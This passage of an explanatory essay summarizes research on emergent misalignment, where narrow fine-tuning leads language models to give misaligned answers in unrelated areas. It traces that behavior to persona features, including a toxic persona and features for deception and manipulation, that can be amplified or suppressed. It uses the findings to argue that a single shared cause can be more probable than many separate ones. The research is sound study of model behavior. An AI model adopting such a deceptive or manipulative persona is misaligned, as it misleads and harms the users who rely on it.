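Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a simpler explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first showed that the effect also occurs with other kinds of training data and in models without safety training. They then compared the models' internal features before and after the narrow training. Several features for "misaligned personas" stood out, and one for a toxic persona controlled the bad behavior most strongly and could also be used to predict which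 models would misbehave. Training a misaligned model on only a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behavior, which would be surprising if it had learned many unrelated habits.

Probability can favor a common cause for the same reason that it often favors one disease over two. Suppose that a model starts giving bad answers in four unrelated areas, and that each change has a 10 percent chance of happening separately. The chance that all four happen independently is 1 in 10,000. Suppose instead that the training has a 5 percent chance of strengthening one shared feature, which then affects each area with a probability of 60 percent. The chance of all four changes is

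0.05 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.0065

With these invented numbers, the shared feature is about 65 times as probable as four separate changes.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested the idea in four models whose internals outside researchers can inspect. By strengthening a single feature, they made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. This shows that one feature can cause much of the behavior, but not that the narrow training works through it. The reverse experiment is better evidence for that, because adjusting single features in models that were already misaligned brought the rate of bad answers back almost to normal.

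The common cause is still not perfectly simple. Vetter and colleagues found that the narrow training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened others related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. They searched a million web documents for text connected to the features that mattered and found many stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the features come from pretraining, so text prediction may be a root cause here too. But no one could have worked out from "it's autocomplete" which features to adjust or that a few hundred examples could repair the model.

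An explanation is therefore not more accurate just because it has more factors. Someone who insisted on a separate cause for each kind of bad answer would have missed what those answers had in common. The simpler persona explanation was justified because it specified a cause that researchers could strengthen or weaken, and the bad answers changed when they did.
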